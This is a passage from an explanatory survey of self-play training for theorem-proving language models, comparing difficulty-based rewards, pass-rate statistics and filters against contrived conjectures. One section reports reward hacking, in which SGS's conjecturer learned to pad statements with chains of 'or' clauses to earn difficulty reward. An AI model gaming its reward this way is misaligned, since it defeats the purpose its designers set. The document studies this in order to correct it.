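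False statements are common even among problems written by people. Dong and Ma examined 20 random statements that STP had failed to prove in its main Lean run and judged 13 of them unprovable. One of the 20 was the statement that *f*(*f*(*x*) + 1) = *f*(*x*) + 1 for every function *f* on the real numbers. This is false when *f* is always zero, and the original problem presumably included a condition on *f* that was lost. Most of the 20 were accurate translations into Lean, so the mistake was often already in the ordinary-language version. Dong and Ma estimate that even a perfect prover could prove only 39 to 69% of the collection, so STP's 28.5% is closer to the maximum than it appears.

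This also affects the comparison with generated conjectures, because some of the computing spent on human-written problems went to statements that nobody could prove. If 13 in 20 of the statements behind the 2.5 million attempts were also unprovable, the success rate on the rest would be about one in 6,700 instead of one in 19,000. This correction is rough because the sample comes from a different run, but the rate on conjectures would still be far higher.

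The proportion of false statements among the unproved ones should also grow during training, because the prover removes only true statements from the list. A collection that seems to be getting harder may therefore just contain a growing share of mistakes. Lin and colleagues report that people who checked a sample of the unsolved problems in one widely used Lean collection found over 80% of them wrongly translated.

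When a proof attempt fails, Lin and colleagues use a Lean command to extract the smaller goals it left open, and they add these to the training problems. Unlike the facts that Minimo recovers by hindsight, these goals have no proof yet and may be false, so they also add the negation of each one. A proof of the negation shows that the original was false. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) instructs a prover to treat "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy and to reject a statement only on the basis of a checked counterexample or a proof of the negation.

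Minimo and STP don't try to disprove their conjectures. Minimo can prove that 2 + 1 = 3, but it couldn't disprove 2 + 1 = 0 even in principle, because its arithmetic leaves out the usual axiom that zero is not the successor of any number. All the axioms it does include hold in a system whose only number is 0, where 2 + 1 = 0 is true.

The reward for a conjecture does not depend on why the proof attempt failed. The conjecturer receives as little for a deep theorem that is slightly too hard for the prover as for a false equation, so it learns to avoid both.

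## Rewards based on difficulty for the current prover

These systems all favor conjectures that the prover proves only some of the time, but they measure difficulty differently and give the highest reward to different levels of it.

### The rules

Minimo searches for a proof of each conjecture only once, so it has no pass rate to go by. Poesia and colleagues instead compute how likely the current policy was to choose the steps of the proof. If the policy gave the steps the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>, the log-likelihood of the proof is

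log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>n</sub>

and a lower total means a harder statement. The system labels the least likely 10% of proofs in the latest batch "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial" and the remaining 40% "easy". These are the labels in the conjecturer's prompt, and the system asks for "hard" statements. Strictly speaking, then, Minimo's conjecturer collects no reward. It learns what hard statements look like and writes more of them.

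Poesia and colleagues checked that the search finds more likely proofs faster, so the measure is a fair substitute for search effort. It also works for statements recovered by hindsight, for which no search was run. But it counts length as difficulty. A nine-step proof with a probability of 80% per step has a probability of 13% overall, so it ranks as harder than a two-step proof with 40% per step and 16% overall. The labels are also relative, so even if a whole batch is easy, the least likely tenth is still labeled "hard".

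STP trains its conjecturer only on conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, after some further filtering and weighting. Dong and Ma allow 32 attempts per conjecture, so this range means one to eight correct proofs. The limit for training the prover is 1/2, so a conjecture with 12 correct proofs is used to train the prover but not the conjecturer.

Bailey and colleagues use a sliding scale in SGS. If *s* is the pass rate, the difficulty reward is

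1 − *s*

unless no attempt succeeded or the conjecture is among the 30% of its batch with the highest pass rates. In those two cases it is 0. Each conjecture gets eight attempts, so the highest possible reward is 7/8, for a single success. The system then multiplies this number by the guide's score.

Two related systems work without formal proofs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) trains one language model to pose and solve small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output, and runs the code to check the answers. A task earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses mathematical questions in ordinary language and has no checker. Its solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The reward is 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, where *p* is the share of answers that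 match the most common one, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers agree. The most common answer became less reliable as the questions got harder, matching GPT-4o's answer for 79% of the questions early in training and 63% later.

### Five conjectures under four rules

Suppose a prover makes 32 attempts at each of five conjectures and proves them 0, 1, 4, 8 and 32 times. For SGS, suppose the conjectures belong to a larger batch in which only the fifth is among the easiest 30%. R-Zero's formula uses agreement between answers, but here we apply it to the pass rate.

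| Correct proofs in 32 attempts | Pass rate | STP | SGS, before the guide's score | Absolute Zero | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | kept | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.125 | kept | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.25 | kept | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 1 | rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules agree only about conjectures that the prover proves in every attempt or in none. A conjecture with a single proof earns almost the maximum in SGS and Absolute Zero and almost nothing under R-Zero's formula, while STP gives the same reward for one, four or eight proofs. A conjecture with 16 proofs would earn the maximum of 1 under R-Zero's formula, 0.5 in Absolute Zero, at most 0.5 in SGS, and nothing in STP.

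The rewards in the SGS column also depend on the rest of the batch. If the other conjectures were mostly very hard, the one with eight proofs could fall among the easiest 30% and earn 0 instead of 0.75. STP's window is fixed, so the other conjectures in a round don't affect whether a conjecture qualifies.

### What a few attempts can measure

The systems only estimate a statement's true pass rate. If that rate is *p*, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A statement with a true pass rate of 2% therefore looks unprovable about 52% of the time with STP's 32 attempts and 85% of the time with SGS's eight. If any of the eight attempts succeeds, the measured pass rate is at least 12.5%, more than six times the true value.

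Errors also occur at the upper end of STP's window. A statement with a true pass rate of 35% is too easy to qualify, but about one time in six it gets eight proofs or fewer and may qualify anyway.

One might expect such errors to average out over thousands of conjectures, but in SGS they change which difficulty earns the most. The formula 1 − *s* seems to favour statements that the prover can only just prove. Those statements usually show no proof at all in eight attempts, though, and then they earn nothing. If we leave aside the guide's score and the cut-off for easy conjectures, a statement with true pass rate *p* earns on average

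(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The first term is the average of 1 − *s*. The second removes the cases in which every attempt fails, each of which would otherwise earn a full point. With eight attempts, a statement with a true pass rate of 2% earns 0.13 on average and one with a pass rate of 50% earns 0.50. The average reward peaks at 0.65, at a pass rate of about 26%. With 32 attempts, the peak is at a pass rate of about 11%.

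SGS's difficulty reward in effect favours statements that the prover proves in about a quarter of its attempts, or somewhat fewer once the cut-off has removed the easiest statements. With more attempts, the same formula would favour harder statements, but 32 attempts take four times as much computing as eight.

### Why the conjecturer depends on the prover's success

All the rules above give no reward for a statement without a proof (or, in R-Zero, very little for a question on which the solver's answers hardly agree). If conjecturing were instead a zero-sum game like chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the conjecturer would earn 1 − *s* for every statement, including those with no proof. It could then earn the maximum by repeatedly writing 1 = 0, and the prover would have nothing to train on.

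The rewards of the two roles therefore partly align. The conjecturer is rewarded only if the prover succeeds at least once. In SGS, the rewards conflict after that, since each further proof of the same statement lowers the conjecturer's reward. In STP, they don't conflict until the ninth proof, when the conjecture drops out of the window.

The conjecturer gets no reward for a statement the prover has mastered, so training should push it towards harder ones. Checking this requires a fixed prover, because the current prover's pass rate can stay level while the problems get harder. Huang and colleagues used a solver saved early in R-Zero's training. It answered 59% of the first stage's questions correctly, but 47% of the third stage's. Each stage's own solver scored 59%, 51.5% and 50.5% on that stage's questions, so the questions got harder roughly as fast as the solver improved.

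Minimo's conjectures became harder over the run, in that its untrained policy assigned lower likelihoods to the proofs from each new batch. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 to 5 steps and the longest from 4 to 9, though part of the increase came from longer and more complicated statements.

### When every pass rate is zero or one

A pass rate between 0 and 1 requires the prover's attempts to differ. If a prover tries induction in half its attempts at a statement and direct calculation in the other half, and only induction works, the pass rate is one half. The conjecturer receives no reward if training makes the prover always choose induction, which raises the pass rate to 1, or always choose calculation, which lowers it to 0.

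Researchers track this loss of variety with entropy, which here measures how unpredictable the model's next token is on average. An entropy near zero means the model writes nearly the same text every time. In the SGS runs with CISPO, the prover's entropy fell quickly, which is why the conjecturer stopped learning.

CISPO makes matters worse because it has the same weakness as the conjecturer's reward. It scores each attempt by how far its result is above or below the average for that problem. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every result equals the average and the prover learns nothing from the problem. So when the prover's attempts lose their variety, both the prover and the conjecturer lose their training signal.

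The prover's entropy stayed stable with the simpler method that replaced CISPO. Without a conjecturer, entropy still fell under the same method, though more slowly than with CISPO. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the generated problems help keep the prover's output varied, which gives the conjecturer a range of pass rates to learn from. They think CISPO might still be usable with an added reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

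Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy also fell outside formal proof, when they retrained Absolute Zero with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It fell more slowly when they stopped training the model to pose tasks. They attribute the faster fall to updates from both roles, which doubled the pressure on a single model. SGS uses separate copies of the model for the two roles, so its conjecturer's training can't directly narrow what the prover writes.

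### Which difficulty teaches most

There is a mathematical argument for aiming at 50%. Methods like CISPO and its better-known relative GRPO learn from the differences between attempts at the same problem. If a correct attempt counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation of the results is

√(*p*(1 − *p*))

which is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest when *p* is one half. At a pass rate of 1/32 it is about a third of the maximum.

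This argument doesn't apply to STP, because STP trains only on correct proofs and weights them so that a statement with one proof in 32 attempts counts about as much as a statement with eight. The best pass rate probably depends on how the prover learns.

Chae and colleagues tested the 50% target by replacing Absolute Zero's formula with 1 − 2|*s* − 1/2|, which still gives no reward when *s* is 0 or 1. The final accuracy on their validation problems fell by 2%, and they concluded that R-Zero's gains must come mostly from other parts of that system. Sampling noise may be one reason the change had so little effect. With eight attempts per task, the original formula would give the highest average reward at a true success rate of about 26%, so the two targets are closer together than they appear from the formulas.

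*Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on contest problems. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems in the style of the AIME, an American high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number. A fixed outside model, GPT-5-mini, wrote variants of seed problems. For instance, if a seed asked for the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, a variant might ask for the radius of its inscribed circle, which requires finding the area first. Training ran for 20 rounds, with 300 new problems in each. After each round, the system measured how many of 16 attempts at each problem succeeded and used the results to choose the seeds for the next round.

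With seeds that the model had solved 8 to 15 times, it answered 16.46% of attempts correctly on two recent contests after training. With harder seeds, solved 1 to 7 times, it reached 11.35%, and with a mixture of both, 11.91%. Neither was clearly different from the 11.53% it reached by training on the original contest problems alone. The trained model also got 5.3% of attempts right on 499 older problems that the starting model had never solved in 16 attempts. Part of that gain is probably sampling noise, since a problem with a true success rate of 2% goes unsolved in 16 attempts 72% of the time.

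The difference between the seed bands is large relative to the scores, but it amounts to about three problems out of 60. Bao and colleagues tested each finished model three times but report only one training run per seed band, so it's hard to know how much the result would vary if they trained again. The order also changed during training. The run with harder seeds was ahead halfway through, at 14.17%, but then lost its whole gain. The run with mostly solved seeds started slowly and did best at the end.

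The band of 8 to 15 applies to the seeds, so it isn't directly comparable to STP's window, which rewards new conjectures that the prover proves at most a quarter of the time. For its new problems, *Question Begets Question* trained the model on the variants it solved closest to 8 times in 16. That target of about 50% is much closer to STP's window of up to 25% than the seed bands suggest.

STP also starts from solved problems. SGS starts from unsolved targets, but it asks for something simpler than the target, whereas GPT-5-mini's changes were meant to keep the difficulty roughly the same. Bao and colleagues explain the poor result with harder seeds by saying that variants of very hard problems were therefore often too hard as well.

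Two further differences could justify a lower target in formal mathematics. A correct proof is a real success even if it is the only one in 32 attempts, but a correct numerical answer can come from faulty reasoning. Where no proof assistant checks the work, a very low success rate may also mean the question is badly posed or its reference answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues gave this as a reason for training only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 when they removed that filter.

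Timing may also matter. STP's conjecturer trains on statements that were hard in the last round, while the prover trains on their proofs. Similar statements will probably be easier for the prover by the next round, so a conjecturer aimed at a 25% success rate may produce statements with a rate closer to 50%. Running STP again with the window centred on 50% would test this.

Even a well-chosen pass rate is only indirect evidence that training on a problem helps the model. *Absolute Zero* describes its reward as an estimate of how much the model would improve by training on a task, but its formula uses only the current success rate. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that learn to use tools on images, makes this objection to R-Zero's formula. The formula measures the solver's uncertainty, and a solver can be uncertain about a question that would teach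 it nothing about using tools.

Conversely, an unproved conjecture can be useful. In Minimo's arithmetic runs, the share of conjectures that the prover proved fell after the third round, yet the prover continued to improve on human-written theorems. The failed searches still produced true statements to train on. Poesia and colleagues concluded that it is unclear what an ideal conjecturer would do, since even false conjectures may be worth proposing if trying to prove them teaches the prover something.

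## Why difficulty rewards produce contrived statements, and the corrections tried

A conjecture can be hard for the prover and still be worth very little. In group theory, Minimo's early conjectures included *e* = *e*, where *e* is the identity, the element that changes nothing when multiplied with another. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that for every element *g* of the group,

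if *e* = (*g*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, then *e*<sup>2</sup> = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>)))

The proof took nine steps, but the conclusion only repeats the assumption with four unnecessary copies of *e* added. Multiplying by *e* has no effect, so the left side is *e* and the right side is (*g*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>. A statement like this is called contrived because it is hard only through length or convolution and teaches the prover little.

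Minimo ranks such a statement as hard because longer proofs count as harder, and clearing away the extra identities takes extra steps.

Poesia and colleagues blame the fixed library, which forces Minimo to start every proof from the axioms. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so the search soon can't reach deep theorems. The harder statements it can still prove are mostly longer, more complicated versions of easy ones.

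That explains Minimo well, but it can't be the full explanation, because much the same thing happened in Lean, which has a large library. Bailey and colleagues ran SGS without its guide, so the conjecturer was rewarded for difficulty alone. After about 4 million model outputs, roughly halfway through the run, it began to write conclusions with many clauses joined by "or". The share of conjectures with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the human-written targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

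The conjecturer probably uses "or" because an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true. Suppose each clause it can write has a 30% chance of being provable. A single clause then gets no reward 70% of the time. If the conjecturer joins five such clauses with "or", and their chances are independent, at least one is provable 83% of the time. The prover still has to find the right clause, so it will fail on some attempts. This makes the statement provable but not easy, which is enough to earn the difficulty reward. But the prover is only practising picking a clause from a list, which is of little use for targets that rarely contain such lists.

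Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Clutter is probably an easy hack to learn because it can build up gradually. Adding a clause makes a statement slightly harder, so it scores slightly higher, and the next round of training makes such statements more common. Bailey and colleagues think they saw the problem so clearly because they trained for much longer than earlier studies did.

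### Comparing the proof with the statement

Dong and Ma had already built a filter against clutter into STP. It looks at the conjectures that have passed the tests on pass rate and use of the lemma, and computes for each conjecture *c*

*E*(*c*) = (length of the shortest correct proof found) / (length of *c*)

The system then drops the 20% of conjectures with the lowest scores. A 200-symbol statement with a 60-symbol proof scores 0.3, while a 50-symbol statement whose shortest known proof is 150 symbols scores 3. A low score suggests that most of the statement is unnecessary.

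One of the sample conjectures in Dong and Ma's appendix shows the sort of clutter a language model can write. It is about three positive numbers that add up to 1, and half of its conclusion is

1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)<sup>2</sup> + 1/(*b* + *c* + *a*)<sup>2</sup> + 1/(*c* + *a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup> ≥ 3/4

Each of the three sums in brackets is 1, so this is a long way of writing 3 ≥ 3/4.

The filter should work well against chains of "or". Proving one clause is enough, so extra clauses lengthen the statement without lengthening its shortest proof. The filter would be less effective against the padding in Minimo, where superfluous identities lengthen both the statement and the proof, so the ratio may not fall. In Lean, a single simplification command can often remove such padding, which would expose it.

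But the cut-off is relative, so the system drops a fifth of the conjectures in every round, even if all of them are good, and keeps the rest, even if nearly all of them are contrived. The filter also affects only the conjecturer's training, so the prover can still train on proofs of dropped conjectures.

### Matching the practice to the unproved problems

In early experiments with STP, Dong and Ma found that after several rounds, most of the conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seed theorems included number theory. They attribute this partly to the large share of inequalities in the problem collection.

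Judging conjectures one at a time can't prevent such narrowing, because the thousandth inequality may be just as short, hard and provable as the first. The correction has to account for the whole batch. Dong and Ma weight each selected conjecture in the conjecturer's training so that the weighted batch resembles the unproved human-written statements as closely as possible.

Dong and Ma use the Wasserstein distance to measure how closely the conjectures resemble the unproved statements. If we picture two distributions as heaps of sand, this distance is the least work needed to move one heap into the shape of the other. Here, one heap lies evenly over the unproved statements and the other lies over the conjectures. Moving sand between a conjecture and a statement takes little work if the model represents the two similarly. To compare them, the system averages the model's last hidden layer over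 the text of each. Since the model trains on proofs, Dong and Ma expect statements with similar proof techniques to have similar representations.

The system can choose the weights of the conjectures freely, so the solution is very simple. Each unproved statement's whole share goes to the nearest conjecture.

Suppose that the system has selected three inequalities (A, B and C) and one conjecture about divisibility (D), and that five human-written statements remain unproved. Two of these are inequalities, one closest to A and the other to B. The other three are about number theory and closest to D. Each unproved statement has a share of one fifth. If we scale the weights so that they average 1, we get:

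| Conjecture | Unproved statements closest to it | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (inequality) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B (inequality) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C (inequality) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D (divisibility) | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |

Inequalities fell from three quarters of the training data to two fifths, matching their share of the unproved statements. Very large weights could make training unstable, so once a conjecture's weight exceeds 3, the remaining statements go to the next closest conjecture.

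A human choice also steered the conjecturer towards the kinds of problem in two small benchmark collections. In the second half of the main Lean run, each statement from those collections counted towards its 128 closest conjectures instead of only the closest one.

Reweighting can only favour conjectures that already exist. If the conjecturer wrote nothing about divisibility in a round, the three number theory statements would give their weight to whichever inequalities were closest. Reweighting also treats every unproved statement as a worthwhile goal, including the many that are false, so some of the weight probably goes to conjectures that resemble false statements. Dong and Ma's ablation study, which removed parts of the system to measure their effect, tested the generated conjectures as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the filter or the reweighting helps.

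Systems that train on ordinary-language questions have similar problems, and some use simpler corrections. In *G-Zero* (2026), one model writes a question together with a hint, and its reward depends on how much the hint shifts another model's response. Long-winded text can shift a response artificially, so the system subtracts a penalty for length. It also penalizes questions that share much of their wording with others in the batch.

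Questions can be worded differently and still pose the same problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) uses the name "Diversity Illusion" for training sets that look varied but are not, and judges variety by the reasoning skills that a question exercises. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the questions stagnated early in self-play and that standard diversity measures didn't show it. It points out that ordinary-language questions lack the verification available elsewhere, so a model can earn its reward "without any grasp of why a question is hard". Minimo and SGS show that formal checking doesn't prevent this.

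### The Guide in SGS

Bailey and colleagues used a language model, the Guide, to judge whether a conjecture is worth practising on. The Guide started from the same model as the prover and the conjecturer, but its weights stay fixed during self-play. The original model produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time, so they first trained the Guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the rate to over 99%.

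The Guide reads the target and the conjecture, then gives three marks:

- **Relevance**, from 0 to 5. A conjecture from the same area of mathematics gets 2, and one that would make the target much easier to prove gets 5. An exact copy of the target gets 0.
- **Redundancy**, 1 if the conjecture has assumptions that its conclusion doesn't need and 0 if not.
- **Complexity** of the conclusion, from 0 for a single clear claim to 4 for a long "or" of unrelated clauses.

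If the complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is 0. Otherwise it is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. The highest possible score is 8. A clean conjecture that is directly useful for the target, with a relevance of 4, scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If it also had an unneeded assumption and a conclusion made of two closely related alternatives (complexity 2), it would score 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. A clean conjecture with no relation to the target, with a relevance of 1, also scores 4, so tidiness counts for a good deal.

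The system multiplies the Guide's score by the difficulty reward, so a conjecture earns nothing if either is 0. If the two were added, a convoluted statement that scored 0 could still earn a reward by being hard enough. Multiplying also discourages copying the target. A tidy copy would get 3 points from the Guide, but the target is unsolved, so the prover would almost certainly fail to prove the copy and the difficulty reward would be 0.

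With the Guide, the conjectures stayed at about the same length and share of "or" conclusions as the human-written targets. The Guide's average score also started high and stayed there, but that alone would be weak evidence, since a conjecturer could learn to write statements that the Guide overrates. The length and the share of "or" conclusions don't depend on the Guide's scores, and they suggest that the conjecturer did not learn to exploit the Guide's scoring, at least not through those two features.

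People decided what counts as contrived, and the model applied their rule to each conjecture. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run in which they read the generated problems, identified flaws and changed the Guide's prompt to penalize them. The prompt explicitly mentions chains of "or", probably because people had seen them. If a different kind of clutter appeared in a longer run, someone might have to notice it and change the prompt again.

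The Guide also scores the two statements without any information about the prover's current abilities, so it would give the same pair a similar score in round 1 and round 200. Bailey and colleagues expect this not to be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone changes as the prover improves. They suggest training the Guide on which conjectures were soon followed by a solution of their target.

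### Removing parts of SGS

To find out which parts of SGS matter, Bailey and colleagues trained versions with some parts removed, all on the same 3,323 targets. The prover learned the same way in every version.

| Version | Target in the prompt | Conjecturer learns | Guide | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | yes | yes | yes | most (estimated ceiling 67.1%) |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | slightly fewer (estimated ceiling 65.5%) |
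| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | fewer again, but more than without a conjecturer |
| No target | no | yes | no | no more than without a conjecturer |

Each ceiling is the level at which an S-shaped curve, fitted to the share of targets solved so far, would eventually flatten out. To test the fit's reliability, Bailey and colleagues repeated it 100 times for the main run, each time with a random half of the data. The estimated ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and the researchers advise caution about smaller differences. The Guide's advantage of 1.6 points, or about 53 problems, is only a little larger, though the version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training. Refitting the curve to half the data tests the stability of the fit but doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first.

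The target in the prompt made a much bigger difference. The version without targets and the version without the Guide both rewarded difficulty alone and differed only in the prompt, but only the version without the Guide, which kept the targets, improved on ordinary reinforcement learning. The prompt without a target asked for an "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem in a random area of mathematics, which evidently did not work as well as giving a particular problem to work towards.

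The frozen conjecturer also lacked the Guide, so the fair comparison is with the version that lacked only the Guide. Both had the target in the prompt, but only the version without the Guide was trained on the difficulty reward. It did better than the frozen conjecturer, even though it ended up writing statements made of many clauses joined by "or". The frozen conjecturer couldn't develop this fault because it wasn't trained, but it soon ran out of useful problems.

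So contrived statements seem to waste practice more than they harm the prover. Training the conjecturer with a difficulty reward still worked better than not training it, at least over 200 rounds. The chains of "or" dominated only in the second half of the run, after the prover had learned from many ordinary conjectures, so their effect might be larger in a longer run.

### When the number of theorems grows but their variety doesn't

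The experiments don't settle whether self-play should be expected to reach new mathematics or only more of the same. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) approaches this question with a mathematical model in which theorems are points in a network. Two theorems are linked if every prover of a given kind would succeed about equally often on both. A conjecturer is a random walk on this network, moving from a theorem to one of its neighbours.

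Let us say that a prover knows a theorem if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts. (The theory allows other thresholds.) The success rates of two neighbours may differ by at most half of this threshold, which is 25 percentage points here. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The system starts with some theorems that already have proofs and trains the prover until it knows nearly all of them.
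2. The conjecturer moves from these theorems to their neighbours.
3. The prover succeeds on a neighbour of a known theorem in at least a quarter of its attempts, so it soon finds a proof.
4. The prover trains on the new proofs until it knows nearly all of the new theorems, and the process repeats.

How fast the prover's knowledge grows depends on how many links lead out of any group of theorems. Chen and Li require that there is some number *κ* such that, for every finite set *A* of theorems,

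*κ* · |∂*A*| ≥ deg(*A*)

Here |∂*A*| is the number of links that lead out of *A*, and deg(*A*) is the total number of neighbours of the theorems in *A*, counted separately for each theorem. So at least a fixed share of the links, 1/*κ*, must lead out of *A*, however large *A* becomes.

An infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition with *κ* = 3. For any *n* theorems that form a connected piece of the tree, the neighbour counts add up to 3*n*. The piece has *n* − 1 links inside it, and each is counted twice in that total. That leaves 3*n* − 2(*n* − 1) = *n* + 2 links leading out, which is always more than a third of 3*n*.

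An infinite line, on which every theorem has two neighbours, doesn't meet this condition. The neighbour counts in a stretch of *n* theorems add up to 2*n*, but only two links lead out of the stretch, one at each end. The ratio is 1/*n*, or one in a million for a million theorems, so no value of *κ* works for stretches of every length.

The prover's set of theorems grows much faster on the tree than on the line. Suppose it starts with one theorem and in each round adds every neighbour of the theorems it already has. On the tree, it has 4 theorems after one round, 10 after two, 22 after three and 3,070 after ten. On the line, it has 21 after ten rounds.

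The tree example has wider relevance because every infinite network that satisfies a closely related condition contains a tree that satisfies it too, as Benjamini and Schramm proved in *Every Graph with a Positive Cheeger Constant Contains a Tree*. The line resembles one of Chen and Li's own examples, a family of theorems in a finite system of arithmetic. Each theorem states that a given number is some power of a fixed number *g*, and its proof is the exponent. Multiplying the given number by *g* raises the exponent by one, so each theorem has two neighbours and the family forms a ring. On a very large ring, a prover that started from one theorem would gain at most two theorems per round.

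Chen and Li prove that under their condition, the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If *ε* is the share of the training theorems that the prover fails to learn in each round, the guaranteed number grows each round by a factor of

((1 − *ε*) / (1 − 1/(2*κ*<sup>2</sup>)))<sup>2</sup>

provided that *ε* is less than 1/(2*κ*<sup>2</sup>). For the tree, *ε* has to be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If it is close to zero, the guaranteed growth is about 12% per round. That is much slower than the near doubling in the example, because the guarantee has to cover a conjecturer that wanders at random and every network with the same *κ*.

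A large collection of theorems can still be narrow. Chen and Li give the example of a prover that knows ever more complex arithmetic problems, and they cite Minimo and STP's trouble with contrived statements as their motivation. Their measure of diversity counts the theorems within a few links of something the prover knows, roughly those it could prove with a few extra steps of reasoning. A prover that knows six theorems in one dense cluster has fewer others within reach than one that knows six spread over two clusters.

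Where the connectivity condition holds, this kind of diversity generally grows with the number of theorems, because many links lead out of any finite set. When the network consists of dense clusters with few links between them, the number of theorems can grow while diversity barely increases. Suppose there are four clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem links to the other 999 in its cluster and to one in each of the other three clusters. A random walk leaves its cluster with a probability of 3 in 1,002 at each step, or about 0.3%, so it can spend hundreds of rounds on similar theorems. Something similar happened in STP's early experiments, where the conjectures drifted into algebra, although the many inequalities in the collection may explain this just as well.

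Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours from which a random walk would reach different theorems. In the example, the 999 neighbours inside the cluster lead to much the same theorems, so the conjecturer treats them almost as a single option and would leave the cluster about 75% of the time. STP's reweighting serves a similar purpose, but it needs a collection of human-written problems to identify areas that need more practice, whereas Chen and Li's method uses only the links between theorems.

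The theory has no test for contrived statements, though. Multiplying either side of Minimo's padded equation by another *e*, or adding an unnecessary assumption, gives a neighbouring statement that is just as pointless. Each of these can be padded again in several ways, so a prover could learn exponentially many of them. It could also score well on the measure of diversity, which counts the theorems within reach whether or not they matter.

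Its conjecturer is also much simpler than a real one. It follows the same random walk whatever the current prover can do, so it has no difficulty reward to exploit. It has no natural way to combine two results, because it always moves from one theorem to a neighbour. Chen and Li acknowledge that their conjecturer starts from only one theorem at a time, whereas someone who knows that X implies Y and that Y implies Z can conjecture that X implies Z.

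## Rewards based on usefulness and measured improvement

A difficulty reward depends only on how the prover does on the conjecture itself. Some systems reward a conjecture if it makes another statement provable or if practice on it makes the learner better at other problems.

### Why researchers preferred progress to difficulty

The idea of rewarding improvement comes from research on curiosity in machines. The programs in this research have a model that predicts what their surroundings will do next, and a controller that chooses actions. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an earlier attempt by Schmidhuber that rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong. The controller was supposed to seek out what the model hadn't learned and move on once the model had learned it. But where the surroundings behave at random, the model's predictions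 keep being wrong, so the controller keeps getting rewarded even though the model learns nothing.

Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the change in how reliable the predictions were. He tested this in a simulated 100-state world that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the program explored at random. He also pointed out that the principle applies to choosing training examples for any learning system, which is what a conjecturer does.

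Rewarding predictability also fails. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes two robots whose predictions never improve. One always stays in the dark, where nothing surprises it, and the other faces a screen of white noise, where everything does.

The difficulty rewards for conjecturers already exclude these two extremes, because a statement that the prover always or never proves gets no reward. Between the extremes, a difficulty reward can still favor questions on which the model makes no progress. Suppose the question is whether a hidden coin shows heads. The model can only guess at random, so its success rate will stay at 50% however long it trains. A reward that peaks at a 50% success rate would give this question the maximum in every round, while a reward for progress would give it nothing.

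Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built a robot that seeks learning progress. A robot's average prediction error can drop without any learning if it switches from gripping objects, which it predicts poorly, to following a moving target, which it predicts well. Their system therefore sorts situations into kinds and compares errors only within a kind. They also warned that comparing errors just before and after a single experience can pick up random fluctuations, so they averaged the errors over a longer period.

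Both problems can occur in mathematics. If a conjecturer switched from number theory to easy algebra, the prover's success rate would jump without any learning. Measuring improvement reliably requires testing the prover on the same problems before and after training, enough times to distinguish learning from luck.

### Two kinds of usefulness

The survey *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) distinguishes two ways a conjecture can be useful. It can be a lemma that helps prove a particular theorem, or its proof can be good training data for proving other theorems.

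The first test predates self-play with language models. Large formal libraries contain millions of small proved facts that nobody has named or reused. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) estimated how useful each of these would be for proving further theorems and gave the best ones to automatic provers, which then proved significantly more theorems.

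*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes a more ambitious definition, in which a new theorem is useful to the extent that, together with the theorems already known, it compresses the set of all provable mathematical statements. An ugly variant of a known theorem would then have no value unless it was shorter or helped more with other proofs. This would rule out contrived statements, but no system can work with the whole set of provable statements, so designers need a narrower test.

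### Rewarding what completes a proof

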